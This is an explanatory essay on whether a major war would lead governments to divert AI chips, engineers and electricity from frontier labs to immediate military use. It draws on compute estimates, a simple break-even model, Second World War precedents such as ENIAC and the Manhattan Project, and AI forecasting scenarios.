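# Would a major war divert AI computing power and engineers from frontier development to immediate military use?

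## What could be diverted, and from what

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models come from a small group of companies called frontier labs, of which Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are the best known. Each generation of their models has taken more computing power, research effort and money than the one before. Building stronger general AI in this way is called frontier scaling. Armed forces also use AI, for intelligence analysis, targeting and cyber operations, and they might want much more of it in a large war. A government could then divert chips, engineers and electricity from the labs to the war, which would slow progress towards stronger models. It could also leave the labs' resources in place, either because it expects future models to determine the war's outcome or because it can meet its military needs from elsewhere.

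### What frontier scaling consumes

Training is the computation that produces or improves a model. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, starts out as billions of adjustable numbers. Computers feed it text, measure how badly it predicts what comes next, adjust the numbers slightly and repeat. Training a recent frontier model takes around 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). If everyone on Earth did one operation a second, the training would take about 400 million years.

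Inference means running a finished model to answer questions, analyse data or act. By Ostrovsky's figures, one chatbot answer takes some 100 trillion operations, so a single training run takes about as many as a trillion answers. But a lab trains a model once and then runs it for a very large number of users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute (the industry's word for computing power) went to serving users in 2025 and the other half to research and training. On the research side, labs use many times as much compute on experiments, dead ends and unreleased models as on the final training run.

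Both kinds of work run on GPUs, chips that descend from graphics processors and perform huge numbers of simple operations at once. Nvidia sells the most. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium do the same job, and people loosely call them GPUs too. A training cluster connects thousands of GPUs so that they can train one model together. Its network must be fast because the chips exchange partial results throughout the run. Inference needs less from the network because a small group of chips can hold one copy of a model and answer requests independently of the rest.

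AI chips differ so much in computing power that a plain count of them means little. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, therefore converts them into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. It compares each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations with the H100's, as *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. On this measure, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running in data centres, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The stock is larger now. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026.

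The frontier labs use a good deal of this, though probably less than half. Epoch AI gives these estimates for December 2025, in H100-equivalents:

| Lab | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
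| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million. Other chips run the systems that select social media posts and advertisements, cloud customers' workloads, smaller developers' models, and AI for images, biology and robotics.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use. Anthropic has committed to pay roughly $800 billion for compute, according to its share filing, as cited in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A government that wanted a lab's chips would therefore often have to deal with the company that owns them. In most cases it would be the American government, because 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and only about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI.

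The engineers are harder to count. Anthropic had roughly 5,000 employees when it filed to go public in June 2026, according to an online digest, Mentat's *The first frontier lab files*. That figure is imprecise and doesn't show how many are specialists. Epoch AI cautions that many of OpenAI's employees work in support roles. The people who can design and carry out a frontier training run may number a few thousand across all the leading labs, but this is a guess from total headcounts. There is better evidence that the labs compete for them. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes companies that pay repeatedly to recruit or retain "the same small circle of people". It adds that research programmes depend on trust, institutional knowledge and teams that stay together for long periods. If so, drafting thirty people from a team of a hundred could reduce the team's work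 by much more than 30%.

An AI chip draws around 1,000 watts of electricity at full load, about as much as a microwave oven. AI computing worldwide used tens of gigawatts in mid-2026, which Ostrovsky compares to the peak demand of New York State (about 31 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI). In the United States, AI computing accounts for only a few percent of annual electricity consumption, less than lighting, but the load is highly concentrated. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Amazon and Anthropic's at New Carlisle, can supply about 1,037 megawatts to its computers, more than the roughly 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego draws on average. Ending frontier training would therefore have little effect on a national grid, though it might have a noticeable effect on a regional one.

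### What armed forces would do with them

The immediate military uses of AI are mostly inference. In intelligence analysis, a model might translate a day's intercepted radio traffic and pick out the few messages that mention a bridge or a unit of interest. In logistics, it might estimate which spare parts a brigade will run out of next week and plan the lorry routes to deliver them. In cyber work, attack and defence are similar tasks, since a model searches either an enemy's software for flaws that would let an intruder in or its own side's software for the same flaws so that engineers can fix them in time.

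The US military has already used AI for target selection on a large scale in wartime. During Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 American campaign against Iran, US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude inside Maven, a system from the software company Palantir. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the command used it to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

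Drone autonomy differs from the other military uses because the model has to run on a small chip in the aircraft. Many attack drones now trail a fibre-optic cable through which a distant pilot steers them. A reader's comment under the essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* describes the next step, a drone that needs no cable because it can recognise and classify targets by itself after a short order from headquarters. Such a drone would not need a data centre in flight, although somebody would have to train its model beforehand.

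### What counts as diversion

Diversion means moving existing compute, engineers or electricity from frontier scaling to military work that is usable in the current war. If a defence ministry takes over chips used to select advertisements, there is no diversion, because the frontier labs lose no compute. The same is true if a lab sells the army access to its model and rents extra chips to handle the traffic. If the lab instead stops an experiment to free the chips, that is diversion, even if no official ordered it. A government that pays a lab to train a stronger model for use in five years is not diverting anything, because the lab is still doing frontier scaling, only for a different customer.

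Newly made chips are a borderline case. If the military gets priority on them, a lab keeps its existing computing power but loses its growth, which scaling mostly depends on. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. A lab that started with the same amount and added none would have ended the period with about 6% of what OpenAI had.

War could also slow AI without diverting anything, for example by cutting the supply of chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, most of them in Taiwan (Epoch AI, *What you need to know about AI chips*, 2026). *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a conflict over the island would almost certainly slow AI for this reason. It cites one estimate that rival manufacturers would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world production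 of microprocessors would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

War can also reduce investment in AI. The war in Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping and cut the oil income of Gulf states whose AI investments reportedly total $300 billion, according to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026). Epoch AI considered this the war's most important direct effect on AI, but still a modest one, because Gulf states invest tens of billions of dollars a year in AI and the industry's total capital spending may soon pass $1 trillion. War can also expose data centres to attack. Iran struck Oracle and Amazon data centres in the Gulf, interrupting Amazon's services, and its Revolutionary Guard threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a gigawatt-scale site under construction for OpenAI.

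Diversion differs from these cases, in which the resource disappears or never arrives. The chips keep running and the engineers keep working, but somebody has chosen a new purpose for them. That choice raises questions about law and strategy that a bombed data centre does not. Diversion can also coincide with a loss of supply. If Taiwan's factories stopped, a lab could not easily replace chips that the army had taken, so the same diversion would hurt it more.

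### Short wars and long ones

How much could be diverted depends largely on the kind of war. The American campaign against Iran reached a ceasefire after 38 days. Epoch AI thought at the time that even many more months of closure in the Strait of Hormuz would not matter greatly to the AI industry unless the war escalated dramatically. In a war of that size, a government has little time or reason to reorganise an industry, so it uses the models and contracts it already has.

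In a long war that mobilises the whole economy, governments ration materials, direct labour and close down civilian production, and they accept losses that they would never accept for a six-week air campaign. The need for military AI would probably be larger, and there would be time to convert data centres and retrain staff. But frontier research would also have more time to produce useful results before the war ended, which strengthens the case for letting the labs continue it. Epoch AI found that a leading chip typically drops out of frontier training about four years after its release, though it remains widely used for other purposes. So by the end of a five-year war, many of the chips that a government took at the start would have left frontier training anyway.

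Leaders could also change their minds about AI during a long war. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a war over Taiwan might well begin before either Washington or Beijing attaches much importance to artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work), and that leaders might recognize its importance during the fighting. A government could therefore take computing power and engineers from the labs in the first year and try to rebuild the labs in the third.

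### Three answers

Some expect that a major war would divert compute, engineers and power from the labs, because commanders under fire want tools that work now. Others expect leaders to protect frontier development, even if that somewhat weakened the front, because they would think the strongest AI could decide the war or the peace after it. A third view is that the two uses would hardly compete, because military AI needs too little of what the labs have, or needs different resources.

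These views differ partly over what leaders would want, which nobody can settle in advance, but they also differ over matters of fact. One is how much compute a war uses. If it is a tiny share of the world's stock, leaders' wishes matter little. Another is whether a training cluster can do military work at all, since its builders designed it for a different job and a system needs official approval, or accreditation, before it may handle classified data. A third is what a government can compel. In the United States this depends largely on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president put defence orders ahead of other customers' orders. A fourth is whether fundamental research stalls or speeds up when a country mobilises, on which earlier wars offer some evidence. Even if the chips stayed where they were, somebody would still have to decide who gets the engineers and the power.

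## The case that war favours AI that can be used now

Suppose that in the third month of a war a general asks for several thousand GPUs to translate and sort intercepted radio traffic before next month's offensive. A frontier lab is using those GPUs for experiments that may lead, in a year or two, to a model that does this job and many others much better. If the offensive decides the war, the better model will come too late to matter. Leaders at war have strong reasons to prefer help that arrives before the outcome is decided, and the argument for diversion rests mainly on this preference.

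The general's request is also easier to judge. He can name the task, the number of chips and the date he needs them by, and his staff can check within days whether the translations are any good. The lab can't offer anything comparable, because its own staff don't know beforehand which experiments will succeed. An official comparing the two requests can roughly estimate the value of the general's, but has to rely mostly on the lab's assurances about its own.

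A minister may also give way to the general to avoid blame, even while privately thinking the research more valuable. If the minister refuses and the offensive fails, newspapers and political opponents can connect the deaths to that decision. Diverting the lab's computing power and engineers is less likely to draw blame, because nobody sees the model the lab would have built, at least until an enemy builds one.

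The argument is stronger if leaders don't expect AI to become much more important than it already is. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* gives some reason to think a war could start under such leaders. When the essay appeared, bettors on the forecasting site Manifold put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan at about 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030, while some prominent forecasters expected superintelligent AI only in the 2030s. Those forecasts have since changed. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that the essay discusses, reports that all its authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Heads of government may not share this view, but they are more likely to have heard it than they were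 a year ago.

A leader could accept such a forecast and still divert the chips, if the war looked likely to end first.

### A break-even rule

A small model makes this trade-off more exact. It is an illustration with invented numbers and doesn't estimate anything about a real war.

Suppose that one GPU working for an hour is worth 1 to the war now. The same GPU-hour is worth V if the lab spends it on research that pays off after T months, but only if the war is still undecided by then. Otherwise it is worth nothing. Nobody knows how long the war will last, so let its length follow an exponential distribution with a mean of D months. This means that the war is as likely to end in the next month as in any later month that it reaches, however long it has already lasted. The chance that it is still going after T months is exp(−T/D), and a GPU-hour of research has an expected value of V·exp(−T/D).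 A leader who cares only about the war diverts the GPU when

V·exp(−T/D) < 1, which is the same as T > D·ln V.

Take V = 5 and D = 12, so that research is worth five times as much as immediate use if it arrives in time, and the war lasts a year on average. The break-even T is 12 × ln 5, or about 19 months. A project that needs 24 months has an expected value of 0.68 per GPU-hour and loses its chips. One that needs 12 months has an expected value of 1.84 and keeps them. Other assumptions give these break-even times, in months:

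| Mean length of war | V = 2 | V = 5 | V = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| 12 months | 8 | 19 | 36 |
| 36 months | 25 | 58 | 108 |

Doubling the expected length of the war doubles the break-even time, while doubling the value of the research adds only about eight months if the war is expected to last 12 months. A leader's estimate of the war's length can therefore matter more than their opinion of the value of AI research, and leaders who expect a short war but get a long one will have diverted too much from that research.

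The general's case is stronger when research is uncertain. If a project has only a 50% chance of working, its V falls from 5 to 2.5 and the break-even time falls from 19 months to 11, so even the 12-month project would lose its chips. But frontier labs now release improved models every few months, and a model six months away would keep its chips in a one-year war as long as its V was above 1.65. Under this rule, a government would be more likely to stop slow, speculative research than to stop work on the next release.

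The model assumes that the general can use the chips at once, but a data centre may need months of conversion first. If conversion takes C months, the war may end in the meantime, so the general's GPU-hour is worth only exp(−C/D). The leader then diverts when T − C exceeds D·ln V, because only the difference between the two delays matters. With a six-month conversion, the break-even time in the example rises to about 25 months, so the leader would not divert chips from the 24-month project. The model also assumes that every GPU-hour is equally useful to the war. The first thousand chips might be used to translate the most important messages, while the hundred-thousandth might not be needed for anything urgent, so a government would probably take some chips and leave the rest.

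The largest omission is the value of research after the war. Suppose each GPU-hour of research is also worth W to the country in peacetime, whenever the war ends. The 24-month project falls short of break-even by 0.32, so a W of 0.33 would bring it past break-even. That is less than a tenth of what the same research would be worth if it arrived during the war. The argument for diversion is therefore much weaker for a leader who gives any weight to the period after the war, unless defeat would make the peace worthless, as it would in some wars. For example, a government that expects to be overrun within months would place little value on W.

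### Forum arguments and a prediction market

Participants in online discussions of a Taiwan war have argued, usually in a few sentences, that it would divert AI resources to military use. One expects that the US government, at war and without new chip shipments, would use its wartime powers to take GPUs from companies it thought were using them badly and give them to companies or government laboratories that would use them better. According to another comment, wars are typically existential, so a government would repurpose whatever industry it could spare, including the training of another chatbot. A sceptic doubts that today's government could take things from large companies with powerful lobbyists as the government did in the 1940s. Someone replies that the country isn't at war, and that officials would use their powers much more aggressively if it were.

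These comments sound confident, but none includes an estimate of how many chips the government would take or for how long. Some of what they describe wouldn't be diversion. If officials took GPUs from a weak lab and gave them to a strong one, frontier scaling might even speed up.

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts that a war over Taiwan would delay AI development through lost chip supply rather than through diversion of computing power and engineers. Its author complains that AI forecasters mostly leave such a war out or imagine it only as a fight about AI. In one published scenario, China doesn't blockade Taiwan until 2034, and then only in response to American cyberattacks on Chinese AI development. The author calls his thoughts on the consequences mostly speculation and asks people with more expertise to model them.

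Manifold, a site where people bet play money, also has a market on a related question, *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?* It stood at 18% in December 2025. Its creator wanted to find out whether disruption of the chip industry or a boost from massive military research would have the larger effect. The creator plans to settle the bets using a separate forecast of the date of artificial general intelligence, and to cancel them if no war takes place.

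The 18% figure is weak evidence that a war would divert computing power or engineers. Most of the money is on a war failing to bring advanced AI forward, but the comments under the market are about chip supply. One bettor expects the war to be too short for military research to make up for the trouble with chips, and another understands that it would be cataclysmic for the factories. Someone could bet the same way while expecting no lab to give up any GPUs. The creator's question also treats military spending as a possible source of faster progress, whereas the argument for diversion treats military demand as a cause of delay. The market was also small, so the figure would be weak evidence even if the question had mentioned diversion.

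### Electronic computing in the Second World War

A better test of the argument is how officials responded when offered a promising technology during a war. In the late summer of 1940, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was looking for war work. He had just attended a mathematicians' meeting where Bell Telephone Laboratories demonstrated a calculating machine made of telephone relays. Wiener became convinced that a much faster machine could solve partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as heat or air pressure vary over space and time. Much like the computers of the 1950s, his machine would represent numbers in binary, use electronic circuits instead of moving wheels, and store data on magnetic tape.

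In September Wiener sent the proposal to Vannevar Bush, head of the new National Defense Research Committee (NDRC). The NDRC soon became part of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which ran most American wartime research from 1941. Wiener (1956) recalled in *I Am a Mathematician* that Bush saw possibilities in the idea but thought them too far off to be relevant to the war. Bush encouraged him to return to it afterwards and meanwhile to work on things of more immediate practical use.

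This is almost exactly the reasoning in the break-even rule. Wiener reckoned he had been right about ten years before engineers had the techniques to prove it. If Bush expected a war of five years on average, a project ten years from completion would have needed a V above 7.4. Wiener later learned of a second reason. Bush had a very low opinion of designs that nobody had tried to build, and Wiener was not an engineer and "had never put any two parts of it together". Bush had also made his name with analogue machines, which represent numbers by physical quantities such as the rotation of a shaft, and Wiener believed that such machines had already reached their peak. Wiener gave this account sixteen years after Bush turned him down, so it is hard to tell how much each reason mattered.

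Wiener's case also differs from that of a frontier lab because Bush only had to withhold support from a machine that existed on paper, whereas a government that wanted a lab's GPUs would have to take equipment the lab already uses to earn money. Bush did redirect Wiener's time. Wiener considered ciphers, then spent two years on predicting where an aircraft would be when an anti-aircraft shell reached it.

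Something similar happened to other computing projects. *Datum for its Own Annihilation* (Mindell, 1996), a history of control and computing up to 1945, describes work at the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) on electronic digital components for an anti-aircraft computer. In July 1942, the NDRC section that dealt with aiming guns agreed to support the work for a few months. The section's head, Warren Weaver, warned the RCA engineers that he regarded it as long-range and would not let it compete with more urgent projects. He dropped it that November. In recommending this to a colleague, he expressed "genuine scientific regret" but said the work had no real prospect of being directly useful in the war.

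Weaver also had a technical reason. Existing computers were off by about 80 yards at a range of 7,000 yards, while the guns' scatter and errors in tracking the target added another 20 or 30 yards. Making the computer two or three times as accurate would help, but improving it further wouldn't make the guns hit more often.

That same winter, the NDRC ended Wiener's work on predicting the paths of aircraft. His method performed only marginally better than a far simpler one from Bell Laboratories, although engineers widely used his theory after the war. So work that Bush would have preferred to the computer also proved too slow or too complicated. MIT's own electronic computing project ended after its engineer, Wilcox Overbeck, left in 1942 for the Manhattan Project, the programme to build an atomic bomb.

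Over the whole war, the section spent just over $30,000 on Wiener's two contracts and more than half a million dollars on three computers that George Stibitz of Bell Laboratories built from telephone relays. They were slower than electronic machines would have been, but the parts were already in production and the section needed the computers to test gun-aiming equipment. Computing still received money during the war, but the funding favoured machines that engineers could build quickly and that met an existing need.

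The best-known refusal came in 1943, when a group at the University of Pennsylvania proposed the electronic computer that became ENIAC. Samuel Caldwell, an MIT computing specialist who advised the NDRC, doubted that anyone could finish it sooner than five years after the war, and the committee declined to pay. The army's ordnance department funded it instead. The army had an immediate use for the machine, because every new gun needed firing tables and by 1942 the calculations were holding up new weapons. ENIAC missed the war, as Caldwell expected, but by far less than five years. It ran its first calculations at the end of 1945, a few months after Japan surrendered.

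Mindell warns against a single explanation for the refusal. The NDRC's experts had spent years on analogue machines and thought little of the Pennsylvania group's electronics. Their task was also to produce equipment for the field, and a room-sized calculator was not field equipment. Wartime urgency still seems to have mattered a great deal, since Weaver began to fund an electronic digital computer at MIT through the Rockefeller Foundation immediately after the war.

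## The case that leaders would protect frontier AI as a decisive asset

Some people expect leaders in a future war to treat frontier AI as Vannevar Bush treated the atomic bomb. Bush thought Wiener's computer too remote to help in the war, but he backed the bomb, even though nobody had built one of those either and it would need whole new factories. In October 1941 he took the British evidence for the bomb to President Franklin Roosevelt, who told him to press ahead with the research. The project that followed used scientists, steel and copper that could have gone into weapons for the next campaign.

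### The argument and its holders

Those who expect leaders to protect frontier AI reason that a sufficiently strong AI could break into an enemy's networks, fix the vulnerabilities in its own side's networks, and design weapons faster than any human staff. If a few months' lead in such AI lets one side disarm the other, the race between the labs will decide the war, or at least the peace after it. On this view, using a GPU to sort radio intercepts wastes it, because it could have helped lengthen that lead.

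The best-known case that leaders would protect frontier AI as a decisive asset is *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Aschenbrenner (2024). He argued that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, would give a decisive economic and military advantage. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he wrote that a lead of months might decide a war and that the entire American arsenal would probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. He predicted that the government would move a few hundred researchers to a secure site, build a trillion-dollar cluster and "use every GPU we can find". He expected this to be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028, though in December 2026 the leading labs were still rival companies.

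Similar reasoning runs through *AI 2027*, in which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe how a fictional American lab called OpenBrain might race a Chinese rival to superintelligence. They intended it as a prediction, not advice. By August 2027 in the scenario, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI compute, while the rival has 10% and is about two months behind. Compute matters so much at that stage because AI models do most of the research. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of one model on about 6% of its compute, and a later model works so fast that it runs short of chips for its experiments. A government that took the lab's GPUs would therefore deprive it of both AI researchers and the computing power for their experiments.

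If diversion slowed OpenBrain by a sixth while its rival carried on at full speed, OpenBrain would lose a two-month lead in a year. But a war would put the same pressure on the rival, whose military would also need computing power to plan offensives, and if both sides slowed equally, the lead would remain. Diverted chips could also protect the research by helping to defend a data centre against missiles or its network against intruders.

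### What American officials have said and done

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) comes closest to an official endorsement of this view. The top recommendation of the commission, which advises Congress, was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence before anyone else. It asked Congress to let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI equipment a DX rating, the higher of the two priority ratings for American defence orders. An order for a training cluster would then go ahead of most military orders, but not ahead of the nuclear missile programmes that hold the same rating.

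All twelve commissioners voted for the report. One of them, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that countries that first exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power, as Tong reported in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*. Helberg also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI tools that armies use now, so supporting a race to stronger AI doesn't imply opposing immediate military use. Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) found a broad appetite in both parties to outcompete China. The commission's next annual report repeated that leadership in AI and quantum computing would bring an asymmetric advantage, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). But the commission put its recommendation on the race in advanced technologies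 in a classified annex, as The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* reported, so outsiders can't tell whether it still wants a Manhattan Project-style AI initiative.

The executive branch has mostly focused on deploying existing AI. In January 2026, the Pentagon issued a strategy for rapidly integrating AI into combat, intelligence and administration, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. In February, it gave Anthropic a deadline to accept unrestricted military use of Claude, and its threats concerned access to a finished model (ExoBrain, 2026). Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security tells agencies to quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors and to build high-security computing sites to run future ones. The White House fact sheet on the memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*,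 mentions no plan to reserve compute for training stronger models. The government is also expanding its own research computing. CSET (2025), a Georgetown University research centre, reported plans for nine supercomputers at national laboratories, of which the largest AI system would have 100,000 GPUs.

This record is consistent with a government that wants AI tools soon, but it reveals little about what that government would sacrifice in a war. Private investors have paid for the labs' growth, so officials have not had to choose between a frontier model and a military offensive. Aschenbrenner also expects officials to change their minds suddenly. He compares this to early 2020, when New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows weeks before Congress appropriated more than 10% of GDP in response to Covid. If he is right, a government's peacetime budget is a poor guide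 to what it would prioritize in a war.

Even leaders who valued frontier AI would have other priorities. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by people who expect AI to transform the world within a few years, the Pentagon sees a model's hacking ability as a critical advantage, and AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. First place goes to the crisis of the moment, which Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest could be an arms build-up around Taiwan or a new war in the Middle East. That crisis outranks AI until the summer of 2027, and a major war would be harder to displace.

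### Would it arrive in time?

A leader who accepts that stronger AI would win the war must also judge whether it will arrive before the war ends. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, shortened its forecasts sharply in November 2026 and now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) defines this milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human team working without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

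Their main evidence came from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model forecasts had given such a speed-up by November a chance of less than 4%. They then estimated the arrival date in several ways:

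| Method | Superhuman AI researcher | Months from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Their own model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) | 3 |
| Trend in AI's judgement about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 | 8 or 10 |
| Trend in how far Anthropic has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 | about 12 |
| Trend in how much staff say AI adds to their work | Mid-2028 | about 19 |

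Shorter forecasts weaken the case for diversion because they imply that the research is more likely to produce results during the war. In the earlier break-even example, a war of uncertain length that lasts a year on average has a one-in-five chance of continuing after 19 months, so research worth five times as much as immediate use breaks even if it takes about that long. All the dates in the table fall within or close to that limit. A forecast of 2031 would favor giving the chips to the military.

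However, an automated researcher would help in a war only after it had produced something an army could use and the army had adopted it. Cyber operations might benefit within weeks, but a new missile would still need a factory. Even in *AI 2027*, the Pentagon's bureaucracy and procurement rules delay its use of OpenBrain's models. Adding a few months each for development and adoption would push the later dates in the table past break-even, and a three-month war would probably be over before any of them mattered.

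The forecast also depends on what the government does, because Lifland and colleagues extrapolate from labs that keep their chips and continue to add more. A government that took half of those chips would delay the forecast date, which would make its decision look wiser than it was.

The forecasts have also been unstable. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace, a figure they raised to about 75% in July. In the spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. A leader who consulted the group twice that year could reasonably have diverted a lab's chips in January and refused to do so in November. Few heads of government would risk a military campaign on a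 forecast that changes so much, although every revision during 2026 moved towards an earlier date.

### How the atomic bomb won priority

The Manhattan Project shows that leaders at war will sometimes back a weapon that can't help for years, though they take a lot of persuading. Leo Szilard, one of the first physicists to see that a bomb was possible, drafted the letter that Albert Einstein sent to Roosevelt in 1939. The government formed a committee, and Enrico Fermi received $6,000 for his experiments after months of waiting. According to Aschenbrenner, Szilard believed that official sluggishness delayed the project by at least a year. Aschenbrenner uses the episode to argue that governments do eventually take up such technologies, but late.

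A British report changed minds in 1941, after American officials had at first ignored it. It estimated that about 25 pounds of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs, would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT, and that material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. Bush could therefore tell Roosevelt how much uranium a bomb needed, how powerful it would be and when it could be ready, and could cite the fear that Germany was working on one too. The United States began a full-scale effort in December 1941, and Roosevelt approved the construction of production plants in June 1942. Advocates of frontier AI can also offer dates and cite the fear of a rival, but nobody can calculate how much compute a war-winning model would need.

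Presidential approval didn't give the atomic bomb project top priority for materials. In the summer of 1942, the army officers in charge could get only an AA-3 rating for most orders, which ranked those orders behind many ordinary munitions. Leslie Groves, the general who took over in September, drafted a letter authorizing him to use AAA, the highest rating, and asked Donald Nelson, head of the War Production Board, to sign it. Nelson refused until Groves threatened to tell the president that the board would not cooperate. Groves then saved AAA for bottlenecks, since routine use would have disrupted other urgent production. The project's everyday orders didn't reach AA-1 until July 1944.

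The Manhattan Project competed for equipment and materials with programmes such as synthetic rubber and aviation fuel. Copper was so scarce that the Treasury lent more than 13,000 tonnes of silver to wind the magnets in the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Yet the bomb cost only about $2 billion, which was less than 1% of American war spending and, Aschenbrenner notes, less than the cost of the B-29 bomber. At its peak the project took 0.4% of GDP, which would be about $100 billion a year today, according to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis. The AI industry's capital spending may soon be ten times that. Much of this money buys things other than frontier training, but a government that protected the whole build-out would withhold far more from the rest of its war effort than Roosevelt did.

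The comparison is also weak because GPUs have more uses than uranium plants did. Nobody could have used a half-built uranium plant to aim anti-aircraft guns, so once Groves had his factories, the other services had little reason to want them. If training clusters can do military work, generals can request them repeatedly, and the labs' protectors have to win the argument each time.

In 1942 Bush and his colleagues expected an atomic bomb in 1944. The first test came on 16 July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered, so the bomb came too late to use against the country whose rival project had been the main reason for building it. It was ready in time for Japan only because that war lasted longer. It also gave the United States a four-year nuclear monopoly, the kind of peacetime advantage that advocates of protecting frontier AI have in mind.

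### Germany's short war

German leaders faced a similar choice but mostly favored quick results. In February 1940, when they expected a short war, Hermann Göring ordered industry to concentrate on projects that it could finish that year or that promised results by 1941. Firms didn't always obey, and Junkers went on developing the jet engine that later powered the Me 262 fighter. Still, the order shows that a government can neglect long-term projects when it expects to win quickly.

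In the winter of 1941–42, the German army's weapons office reviewed the country's nuclear research and concluded that it would not affect the war soon enough to justify a large effort. In June 1942 the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked Werner Heisenberg and other physicists what they needed. By Speer's later account, they requested surprisingly little and told him to expect nothing for three or four years, by which time he thought the war would be over. He dropped the idea of a bomb that autumn and let modest work on a reactor continue. Speer wrote his account long after Germany's defeat and had reasons to present himself as sensible, but Germany's spending on nuclear research was undoubtedly small. Common estimates put it at about a thousandth of what the United States spent on the bomb.

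Bush and Speer seem to have applied much the same test, whether an atomic bomb would be ready before the war ended, but reached different answers partly because their scientists gave different estimates of how long it would take. The American scientists estimated two years, and the work took three. An optimistic forecast can therefore win resources for a project even if it is wrong, and AI companies, which depend on investors' optimism, would have a strong incentive to give the government optimistic forecasts.

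Germany spent many times its nuclear budget on the V-2, a rocket that could hit London from the continent. Hitler doubted it for a long time but gave it top priority in July 1943, after its developers showed him a film of a successful launch. Leaders can also protect the wrong asset, as the V-2 killed thousands of people but had little effect on the outcome of the war, and it consumed labour and materials that Germany could have used to build fighters. Hitler had seen the rocket fly on film, and a frontier lab would probably have a better chance of winning protection with a demonstration, such as a model breaking into a defended network in front of the cabinet, than with a graph of future abilities.

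### What protection might do to the labs

A leader who decides that frontier AI will win the war is unlikely to leave its development to a few companies in San Francisco. Secrecy would probably come first, because a lead isn't decisive if the enemy can copy it. Lifland and colleagues think that if American labs train a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training method and perhaps the model itself. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that Chinese agents have almost certainly penetrated all the American frontier labs already. Aschenbrenner would respond with extreme vetting, constant monitoring of staff and work inside buildings approved for secret material.

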